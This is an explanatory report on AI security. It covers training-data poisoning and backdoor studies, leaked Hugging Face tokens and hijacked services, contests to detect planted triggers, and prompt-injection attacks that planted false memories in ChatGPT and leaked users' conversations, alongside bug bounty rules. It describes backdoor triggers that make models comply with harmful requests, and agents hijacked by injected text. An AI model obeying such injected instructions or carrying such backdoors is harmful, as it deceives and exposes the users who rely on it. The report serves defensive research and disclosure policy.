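Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents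 into the training text for each of these eight set-ups and repeated every combination three times with different random settings, which made 72 models.

The team planted a harmless behaviour in which the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. This test is useful partly because it works on a model that has had only its first round of training, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training. The team measured how much the trigger increased the text's perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

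The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

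In one of its smaller experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. It was also the main factor when the team planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This backdoor's trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

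Souly and colleagues limit what they claim about commercial models. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first round of training survives realistic safety training, and they consider earlier findings on that inconclusive. In the Pythia experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as making an agent take a harmful action in one specific situation, may require more poisoned examples. The team also put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves, so they did not have to get them past a developer's filters. They released no code or data.

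If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, volume is a minor obstacle. The attacker's main problems are then getting the documents into the training set and making the effect last, so reports about who can write to a dataset matter more.

### Leaked tokens, hijacked services and abandoned names

Many of those reports describe ordinary security mistakes. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how the security firm Lasso searched public code for access tokens left there by accident. A token is a password for programs, and these gave access to accounts on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Lasso found 1,681 tokens that still worked. Of these, 655 allowed changes, including to repositories that held Meta's Llama 2 and the open models Bloom and Pythia. Lasso could also have altered 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of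 thousands of downloads a month.

To prove that it could write to Meta's account, Lasso created an empty model repository there called "test". It also downloaded a private model belonging to Microsoft, which it didn't need to do. Lasso notified Hugging Face and the tokens' owners. Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their tokens the same day. According to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, Hugging Face said that it had invalidated all of the tokens and that they were exposed because users had posted them. Lanyado thought the platform should scan for leaked tokens itself, as GitHub does.

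In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer found a flaw in a service that Hugging Face ran to make models safer. Some older model files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, and the service converted such files into a format that holds only the model's numbers. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that an attacker could take over the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. The attacker could then tamper with other people's models as the service converted them, or use the name of Hugging Face's official bot to propose changes to any repository. Model owners were used to accepting the bot's changes. Among the ten most popular models from Google and the ten most popular from Microsoft, those with an accepted change from the bot were together downloaded more than 16 million times in a single month.

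HiddenLayer tried the attack on a private copy of the service before running a limited test on the live one. It stopped once it had confirmed the flaw and did not take the bot's credentials. It told Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could add safeguards or shut the service down, but it gives no date for a repair. HiddenLayer also warned that someone might already have used the flaw, which a repair would not reveal, and advised owners to check their models. This is difficult because humans cannot read a model's weights.

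Researchers at the security company Wiz reached Hugging Face's servers by a similar route. They uploaded a model containing malicious code and could then read and edit customers' private models, Holmes reported in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism*.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a problem with model names much like the one with expired domains reported two years earlier. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model under it. Programs that fetch the model by name then receive the replacement. Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered some of them and uploaded models that gave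 them remote access to the machine running the model. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. They also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but as of September 2025 they considered the underlying weakness unsolved.

Their demonstration was riskier than Lasso's empty repository because a stranger could have deployed the replacement model while it was online under a name that other people's software might request. A model that only displayed a message would have proved the substitution but not the access to the machine. They removed the hostile code from the model on Google's service after the demonstration.

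In November 2025 Wiz searched for leaked credentials from 50 leading AI companies and found them at 65% of those it analysed. Wiz's *Exposure Report* mentions one token that gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys that exposed the training data behind many private models. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's reports got no response or never reached the company, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them. In those cases, a basic disclosure policy would have helped more than a large reward.

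Lanyado, HiddenLayer and Wiz mention no payment for their reports. All three sell security products or work for a firm that does, so a striking finding advertises their business. This may explain why so much of the research concerns famous names. It also gives researchers a reason to describe their findings dramatically. Lanyado wrote that "the gravity of the situation cannot be overstated". A bounty is more likely to make a difference for a flaw that would attract no publicity.

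On July 25, 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron combined two flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the company's internal code. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) say in *Hacking OpenAI* that they proved this by opening a harmless pull request, a proposed change that others can review, and read nothing sensitive. OpenAI paid them $6,500, according to Waqas (2026) in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*. Access to code is different from access to training data, but a researcher reporting a flaw in a dataset repository could also prove it with a harmless pull request.

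That same month, intruders entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software, and that the intruders then collected credentials and reached some internal datasets. AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face closed both weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. HiddenLayer and Wiz had shown earlier that uploaded files could run code on the platform's servers, but their reports concerned other parts of the system, and repairing those parts did not protect the processing software.

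### Bounties for AI libraries and model files

AI developers use much of the same software, including the libraries that load models and process datasets. A flaw in a popular library affects every company that uses it, but the volunteers who maintain it may have no money for rewards. Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software, tried to solve this by having a third party pay them.

The security company Protect AI relaunched huntr as a bounty platform for AI and machine learning. Its first contest offered $50,000 for work on Transformers, Hugging Face's main library. A separate programme covers model files. Huntr's *New top bounty* lists rewards of up to $3,000 for a flaw in most formats and up to $1,500 for one in pickle, the old format that can contain code. The lower rate makes sense because the dangers of pickle files are well known. Huntr accepts reports about any model format and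 aims to review each one within 45 days.

The researcher Mevlüt Akçam discovered that a malformed model file for Keras, a widely used library, could run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*. Company researchers look for similar flaws without a bounty, and Unit 42 reported some in libraries from NVIDIA and Salesforce. NVIDIA fixed its flaw in a new version of the library, and Salesforce deployed a fix on July 31, 2025.

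These flaws matter for poisoning because the machine that loads the file can often reach a company's training data and models. They are also much easier for a bounty programme to handle. The researcher installs the library on her own computer, loads the file and shows that the code ran, and a triager can repeat this in minutes, without either of them training anything. Software that runs a model locally can also let a researcher demonstrate a lasting effect. In August 2026 NVIDIA patched a flaw in its NemoClaw software after researchers exploited it to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, and persistently change a model's behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) calls this model poisoning, although the researchers tampered with a finished model rather than its training data.

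Attackers look for library flaws too. In the same month, they exploited a critical flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects that developers download 30 million times a month (Ahmed, 2026, *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow*). The flaw lets someone without an account reach a company's internal services and can expose credentials. There is therefore a realistic danger that attackers will find the same flaws as outside researchers, which strengthens the case for paying those researchers.

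Even so, the main huntr programme has closed. Palo Alto Networks acquired the platform in July 2025. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on June 30, 2026, and a month later froze the remaining ones without paying for any it had not processed. It says a major reason was to relieve maintainers of sorting through reports. Huntr had paid the bounties, but volunteers still had to do much of the checking. It now runs contests on systems it controls and judges the entries itself. The programme for model files remains open for now.

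Contests on huntr's own systems may well produce new attack techniques, but they won't find bugs in libraries that companies already use. Huntr advised maintainers to move to alternatives such as GitHub's reporting system.

### Proving an effect without causing one

A researcher can make one trivial change to a dataset to show that she is able to alter it. It is much harder for an outsider to prove an effect on the company's finished model, as Microsoft's 2023 rules required. The studies above avoided this problem in several ways, each of which proves something different.

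| Demonstration | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observing without changing anything, as with the logged image downloads | People still collect data from a source that a stranger can control | Whether altered material would pass their filters |
| A harmless marker, such as Lasso's empty repository | A stranger can write to the repository | Whether anyone trains on its contents |
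| An attack on a private copy of the data or service | The method works on the same data or software | Whether the live system has further protections |
| A small test model | Material of this kind can change what a model does | Whether the effect appears in a larger model and survives later training |
| Replication by the owner | The effect on the owner's own model | How the attacker would get the material in, unless a marker has shown it |

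If the researcher who suspects that planted web pages have biased Google's travel assistant put a random string on her own website and asked Google to search its training data for it, finding the string would prove little, because Google is known to collect web pages. A better marker would imitate whatever the filters are supposed to catch. She might publish many near-identical descriptions of a hotel that doesn't exist, each with its own random string, and report them to Google immediately. If Google found most of them in data that had already passed its filters, she would have demonstrated a way into the training data. The test would also add fake pages to the web, so she should keep the number small and take them down afterwards.

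She could next test the poison on a small model. Souly and colleagues' 2025 results make it harder for Google to dismiss such a test on the grounds that the much larger quantity of clean text behind a commercial model would dilute the poison. This holds at least for simple behaviour and for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researcher still wouldn't know how Google prepares its data or how later training affects the bias. A harmless test behaviour such as gibberish may also be easier or harder to plant than a preference for one hotel chain.

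Some companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a commercial model, so researchers can test poisoning on something closer to the real product. Souly and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Nobody else used the poisoned copies. The method only tests data that the customer adds, so it can't show whether the same material would have worked in OpenAI's own training set.

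GitLab's engineers already write their own test when they receive a report, and an AI developer could similarly run its own tests on reports of poisoned data. It would continue training from a saved, partly trained version of its model twice, once with the suspicious documents and once without them. This takes far less computing than training from the beginning. Souly and colleagues used the same method with Pythia, resuming from a version halfway through its training and continuing for a few hundred steps. To learn whether customers would notice the effect, the developer would also have to put both versions through its usual safety training.

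A company will not want to do this for every report, and the researcher can't force it to. One compromise is to pay in two parts, as GitLab does. The company could pay the first part when a marker proves that an outsider can get material into the training set, because the company should close that route whether or not the material affects the model. It could pay the second part if its own replication shows that the model's behaviour changes.

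The company would also have to say which markers it permits. A rule like Google's, which limits researchers to their own accounts, would probably allow a test page on a researcher's own website. It would not allow creating an empty repository in Meta's account, as Lasso did, because that required someone else's token, even though it did little harm.

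## Contests to find backdoors planted through poisoned training data

A developer that closes a route into its training data still doesn't know whether someone has already used it to plant a backdoor. Nobody knows which commercial models contain backdoors, so it is hard to measure how well outsiders could search for them. Researchers have therefore planted backdoors themselves and run contests to see whether others can find them.

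### Five chatbots with secret triggers

Developers teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests partly by asking people which of two answers is better. A hostile rater can add a secret trigger word to harmful requests and always prefer the answer that complies. The finished model then refuses such requests unless they include the trigger. For a contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five versions of Meta's Llama 2 on feedback poisoned this way, each with a different trigger, and challenged entrants to find the triggers (*Competition Report*, 2024).

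Entrants could download the complete 7-billion-parameter models, 42,000 training examples and a scoring model that rates how safe an answer is. For each chatbot, a team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private questions and averaged the safety ratings of the answers. A team's score was the sum of its five averages, and the lowest score won. The top three teams received $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

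Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The table's last column shows how much of the planted triggers' effect each entry reproduced, using the score with no added string as the baseline.

| | Total safety score | Share of the planted effect |
|---|---|---|
| No added string | 12.0 | 0% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 | 84% |
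| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 | 65% |
| Eighth place | 0.4 | 23% |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly, a phrase about apple juice, and recovered another except for its final exclamation mark. TML beat him with strings that worked better overall. Its string for the apple-juice model shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced even more harmful answers than that trigger did.

Both teams benefited because the five models shared an ancestor. The tokens in a trigger tend to change more than others when a model trains on poisoned feedback, so a token that differed sharply between one chatbot and the others was a likely part of that chatbot's trigger. For four of the models, this comparison cut TML's list of candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. A list of 62 tokens allows fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with roughly 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary.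 Cod instead kept mutating and recombining its best strings and reproduced about two-thirds of the effect.

Rando and colleagues point out that a real investigator is unlikely to have such sibling models. They had also made the backdoors strong by poisoning 25% of the feedback, although earlier work found that 5% is enough. The search took so much computing that two of the three winning teams could not have taken part without the organisers' grants of about 100 hours on a high-end processor. The organisers wondered whether contests like theirs contribute much to frontier research.

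### Finding a trigger that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier series of contests, tested detection and recovery of backdoors (also called Trojans) separately. In the 2022 edition, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), entrants had to sort image-recognition models into clean and backdoored ones. The organisers used AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%, the best existing detector scored 73.7%, and the winning entry scored 99.98%.

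In a final round, entrants faced backdoors that another team had designed to evade detection. The best existing detector scored 60.3%, while two teams scored 100%. This is encouraging for defenders, although the entrants had trained their detectors on similar models that the organisers had already labelled. Entrants did much worse at locating the trigger within an image, where the area marked by the best entry overlapped with the true area by only 28.4%.

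The 2023 edition moved to language models and required entrants to find the actual triggers. The organisers hid 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants knew all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining 800 triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the required outputs. They scored only 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers, while random sentences of a similar kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

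Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won one of the tracks, concluded in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no entrant had identified the planted triggers. When they started their search program at a planted trigger, it usually found a slightly different string that forced the output more strongly. Only about a third of the planted triggers in the smaller model were more effective than every similar string. A program that looks for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the planted one, even if it starts there.

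Whether a report earns a bounty can depend on whether the researcher found the planted trigger or another string that causes the same behavior. Google's 2023 rules excluded jailbreaks but accepted backdoors that changed a victim's account or data. If a researcher reported a meaningless string that made an email assistant delete a user's messages, Google could search its training data for that string. The search would lead to the poisoned examples if she had recovered the trigger, or most of it as Mitka did. If her string were instead like TML's for the apple-juice model, the search would find nothing, and Google could reasonably treat the report as an ordinary bypass even though the model was poisoned.

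### The US government's tests

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a much larger programme called TrojAI, which began work in 2020. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams submitted detection software, and the standards agency NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen. Outside teams could also enter.

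In an April 2024 round on language models, four teams perfectly separated the clean models from the backdoored ones, though the test set had only 12 models. The winning method, BAIT, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one. In its developers' tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for older methods.

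These results did not hold in harder cases. The evaluators ran the four perfect detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to chance. In an October 2024 round with 136 test models, the detectors scored below 60%.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues also consider removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model to be an unsolved problem. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for language models, because the models are so large and triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

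### Where detection stands in 2026

Newer methods do better on some of these problems. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on the biggest commercial models.

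The scanner samples text from the suspect model and relies on that text containing memorised pieces of the poisoned data. This works less well if the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

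Other detectors work until the attacker adapts to them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker took it into account. Publishing a detector helps defenders, but attackers can also learn from it what they have to evade.

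False alarms become expensive when someone scans a whole library of models. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a scanner for the small add-ons that people share to adapt image generators. The scanner caught 96.55% of the poisoned add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. If one add-on in 1,000 is poisoned, a researcher who scans 100,000 of them would get about 97 correct alarms and 10,900 false ones. If she submitted them all to a bounty programme, the programme would spend about $1.6 million reading the false ones, at the $150 per invalid report assumed earlier.

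A company can also leave the backdoor in place and try to block the inputs that trigger it. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter for add-ons to language models that rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger. It also rejected 3.41% of clean prompts, or about one in 29. That is too many for most products, though perhaps not for an assistant that handles payments. The filter has to monitor activity inside the model, which the company can do but its customers usually can't.

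### What contestants have and bounty hunters lack

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran the contest most like a real search. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, without saying what the backdoors did. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights, a service for chatting with the models and inspecting their internal activity, and a small model to practise on. About 15 people found the practice model's backdoor and three completely solved the first large model, according to an update from the organisers that tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

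Access to the weights helped one entrant. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms* reports that prompting the models and studying their activity failed, but analysing the weights partly succeeded. It also notes that an average user could not run a model of that size. Bounty hunters who examine a commercial chatbot can usually only prompt it.

A bounty hunter also doesn't know whether there is anything to find. At SaTML, each computing grant was worth 500 Swiss francs. Suppose she needs that much computing to search one commercial model, with a 1% chance that it contains a backdoor she can find. The reward would have to be 50,000 francs just to cover her expected computing costs. The highest reward on Google's 2023 grid was $13,337. A contest organiser can offer a much smaller prize because searchers know that the backdoor is there.

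One contest for image models did pay for each finding, like a bounty. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a $1,000 prize for each of four secret triggers, to be shared among everyone who identified that trigger. Five entries identified at least one, and two of those identified all four. The triggers were everyday objects. For example, a spoon in a photograph sometimes made the model label the image as a lawn mower. The organisers could check each answer against their own list of triggers, but a company with a real backdoor has no such list and would have to check answers against its training data.

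Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which removes one of the obstacles to finding backdoors. But often nobody will pay for a backdoor found this way. Google's 2023 clause covered only models that Google owns and operates, and huntr's remaining programme pays for flaws in model file formats, not for hidden behaviour that a model has learned.

A developer that keeps its weights secret could copy NIST's arrangement. Outsiders would submit detection software, and the company would run it on its own models, using machines without a network connection, as NIST did. Nobody outside would see the weights. The company could plant harmless backdoors in some copies of its models and pay for each one a detector found, so that entrants had a realistic chance of earning something. It could offer a much larger reward for a backdoor it had not planted. The results on the planted copies would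 also show how far to trust a search that found nothing, at least for backdoors of the same kind.

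## False memories planted in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's weights for planted behaviour. ChatGPT's memory is easier to study because users can read the notes it keeps about them and test whether hostile content changes those notes. A researcher did this in 2024, but OpenAI's bug bounty had no category for what he found.

OpenAI had opened that bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts such programmes, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in its systems (OpenAI, 2023). The rules in force in July 2024 excluded the models' behaviour. OpenAI explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People who found a jailbreak, or got a model to write malicious code, had to use a separate feedback form and received no money, though the safe harbour did cover their research.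 A finding about a model's prompts or answers could earn a reward only if it also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

### Two reports about one weakness

ChatGPT's memory stores facts such as a user's name or tastes and supplies them to the model in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how instructions in a document or image could make ChatGPT store false entries when a user asked about the material. In one demonstration, according to Movieguide's *ChatGPT Security Breach*, ChatGPT recorded that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and thought the Earth was flat. Rehberger could plant dozens of entries at once or delete all of the user's entries. Instructions on web pages worked only a few times, apparently because OpenAI had already added some protection there.

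OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue". He objected that it was a security flaw because the attack damaged the integrity of data stored in a user's profile and affected all future conversations. He did not know OpenAI's reasons, but one may have been that its rules excluded the content of answers, and a false memory changes what the model writes. Rehberger's argument is stronger, since the attack also changes the victim's account. Google's criteria of October 2023 already covered hidden injections that change a victim's account, so the same report about a Google assistant would have had a fair chance of a reward.

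In June 2024 Rehberger sent a second report, with a demonstration on the ChatGPT app for macOS. This time the planted entry made the app send everything the user typed, and every answer, to an outside server. The leak continued in each new conversation. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he had first reported the channel that carried the data in April 2023, and OpenAI closed it in the web version that December. The iPhone app remained exposed, and the macOS and Android apps came out with the same gap despite his warning.

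In July Rehberger's demonstration stopped working, but he found another wording that worked. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September, in version 1.2024.247, and he presented the attack at a conference on September 20. The fix closed the leak, which reduced the damage a hostile entry could do, much as David C recommends for prompt injection. But attackers could still use websites and documents to write anything into a user's memory. Futurism asked OpenAI whether more patches would follow and had received no answer when it published.

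Other researchers soon found related attacks. On December 30, 2024, the security firm Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on planted memories that could leak a user's other memories. OpenAI had repeatedly told the firm to use Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it could not do. Tenable asked for an update six times between January and March 2025, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records no reply and lists the flaw as unpatched. In September 2025 another firm, Radware, used Bugcrowd to report an attack that planted lasting rules in an agent's memory. OpenAI released a fix on December 16, according to SecurityWeek.

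Three parties therefore found ways to plant hostile memories within about a year and a half. This is weaker evidence than if they had all found the same flaw independently, because they used different routes and the later two could have read Rehberger's posts, although an attacker could have read them too.

### How a false memory differs from poisoned training data

In both memory poisoning and training-data poisoning, the attacker alters stored data once, and the change then influences answers to unrelated questions, perhaps weeks later. A victim who gets a strange answer has little reason to connect it with a document they opened last month.

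A false memory is easier to contain and remove than poisoned training data. It belongs to a single account and is stored as ordinary text, so the user can find and delete it, and later conversations will no longer draw on it. Poisoned training examples alter the model that every user shares, and deleting the examples afterwards doesn't undo the change.

A false memory is also far easier for a bounty hunter to prove than poisoned training data, which can't be tested quickly. She can plant an entry in her own test account, start a new conversation and record the changed answer, all within minutes and without affecting anyone else. A triager can then repeat the test.

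Reviewing stored memories helps only the users who do it. The memory feature was on by default, and when ChatGPT saved a new entry it showed a short notice, "Memory updated", that a busy user could easily miss. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly, but deleting an entry doesn't retrieve conversations that have already leaked. A single hostile page can plant a false memory in the account of everyone who asks ChatGPT to read it, although each false memory affects only one person.

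### The rules of March 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It focuses on agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the programming agent Codex, and Connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services.

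| Kind of issue | What qualifies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Text from a third party makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information | Works at least 50% of the time |
| Harmful agent actions | An agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or takes another potentially harmful action | For other actions, plausible and material harm |
| Proprietary information | A model's output reveals private information about its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other company secrets | None listed |
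| Account and platform integrity | A way around limits on automation, account trust checks, suspensions or bans | Access beyond a user's permissions belongs in the security bounty |
| Other flaws | A direct path to user harm | Specific steps that would fix it; OpenAI decides case by case |

The third and fourth rows mainly protect OpenAI, although evading a ban can matter to others if OpenAI imposed it for fraud or harassment.

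The maximum reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible issue reported with clear steps to fix it. OpenAI sets the amount at its own discretion. A report must identify a flaw in the design or implementation of an active product. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI won't pay for suggestions for general product improvements. Any "victim" accounts must be test accounts that the researcher owns. When an agent connects to another company's service, researchers must also comply with that company's terms.

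The program still excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are prompts that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, but a jailbreak that produces something worse is also out of scope unless it meets the case-by-case conditions. The company handles some of the worst cases in private campaigns, including one on biological risks.

The largest change from 2024 is that OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort incoming reports and can transfer them between the two programmes if they arrive in the wrong one. Under the old rules, researchers were not supposed to submit model issues through Bugcrowd. As with Google's single panel, researchers no longer have to predict how the company will classify their findings.

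### Why half the time is a difficult threshold

The 50% rule makes reports quick to check, because an engineer who tries a qualifying attack five times has about a 97% chance or better of seeing it work at least once.

The success rate is a poor guide to danger, though. If a hostile email hijacks 5% of the agents that read it, an attacker who reaches 100,000 agents hijacks 5,000 of them, while a researcher who reports the attack may earn nothing. The success rate is an even worse guide for attacks on memory, because a planted entry stays until somebody removes it, so the attacker needs to succeed only once per victim. If each hostile document has a 10% chance of planting an entry, a user who opens ten of them has about a 65% chance of getting at least one.

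American government testers hijacked ChatGPT Agent with an attack whose success rate was near the bounty's 50% threshold, and OpenAI treated it as urgent. The same attack might or might not have qualified for the bounty. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how many attempts a test should include, and in a test of 20 attempts, an attack that works half the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding at least ten times.

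OpenAI may allow some flexibility. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes rules on Bugcrowd under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The 50% figure in OpenAI's announcement applies to third-party injections, so the looser standard may be meant for everything else. The essay calls 50% far too high in any case, since a suitable flaw could do substantial damage even if it worked in only one scenario.

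Requiring strict reproduction can miss real flaws, as a report to OpenAI's security bounty shows. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT normally and receiving what looked like a stranger's medical records. The first reviewer closed his report as not reproducible. After a wider internal review, OpenAI reopened it, fixed an underlying issue that had occurred "only in narrow conditions", gave the report the highest priority rating and paid him $2,000. OpenAI did not confirm that the records were real or belonged to another user.

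Uzonyi argues that repeating the prompt was the wrong test. Language models can invent a convincing medical file, so a reviewer can tell a leak from an invention only by comparing the output with the company's own records. That seems right for leaks, and only the company can make that comparison. For hijacked agents, OpenAI could also search its logs for other cases where the same kind of text worked, instead of relying entirely on how often the researcher's example succeeds.

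### How OpenAI would handle the 2024 reports now

Rehberger's June 2024 report would easily fit the new programme. Text from a third party took control of a victim's assistant and leaked private conversations, which closely matches the first row of the table. The main uncertainty is which team would keep the report. The security team would have a good claim to it, because the leak depended on an ordinary software fault, a missing check in the macOS app.

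It is harder to say whether the May report would qualify. One of his routes used a connected app, which is among the products OpenAI lists, and it worked well enough that it would probably have met the 50% rule. The web route, which he called "flaky", might have failed it. He had also proposed specific fixes, including asking the user before dangerous operations and limiting how many memories ChatGPT can add at once, which satisfies the requirement for clear remediation steps.

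The difficulty is showing enough harm, since a false entry that gives the user's age as 102 is only a nuisance. Rehberger would have had a stronger case with the deletion of all stored memories, which destroys the victim's data, or with a false entry that steers the user towards a scam. With a demonstration like that, the report should qualify as agent hijacking. Without one, OpenAI could still reject the report, but the reason would be that the demonstrated harm was too small, and Rehberger would know what to add.

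If the May report had been about a Google product, it would nearly fit Google's "context manipulation" category, which covers the persistent tampering itself. OpenAI also requires the researcher to show what the assistant does after it has been tampered with.

### Whether poisoned training data has a place

OpenAI's list of issues doesn't mention poisoned training data, but some poisoning could qualify through its effects. Suppose OpenAI ran the invented assistant that deletes a bank's fraud warnings because someone tampered with its training examples. An agent would be taking a harmful action, the potential loss would be material, and the researcher could propose a specific safeguard, such as asking the user before deleting any message from a bank. She wouldn't have to do the hardest part of the work, which is proving that poisoning caused the behaviour.

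The hotel chain that plants flattering descriptions of itself would probably fall outside this bounty too. A chatbot that recommends the chain takes no action, so a report would have to qualify under the case-by-case clause. The traveller is harmed only after deciding to book, which makes it hard to call the path to harm direct. Removing the planted pages from the training data is a specific step, but the bias would remain until OpenAI retrained the model, and the company could reasonably class retraining as general improvement.

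A researcher who shows only that outsiders can get material into the training set is in a similar position, since no active product has yet harmed anyone. If the route is an unprotected storage folder, she can report it to the security bounty. If it is a weakness in how OpenAI filters web pages, neither programme clearly covers it. Under the 2024 security rules, OpenAI might, in "very limited cases", reward academic research on model safety, the disclosure of model weights, training data and related concerns. That could mean leaked training data as easily as poisoned data, so a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on the problem has little assurance of a reward.

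### Few rewards, and small ones

Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that a few days after the public launch, Bugcrowd's page showed two rewarded safety reports with an average payment of $500. By about June 2026 the total had risen to six, and the average over the previous three months had fallen to $250, the programme's minimum. The essay that gives these later figures also says the programme started in July 2025, so the first two rewards may predate the public announcement. If two reports earned $500 each and four earned $250 each, OpenAI had spent $2,000 on all six, the same amount it paid Uzonyi for one report.

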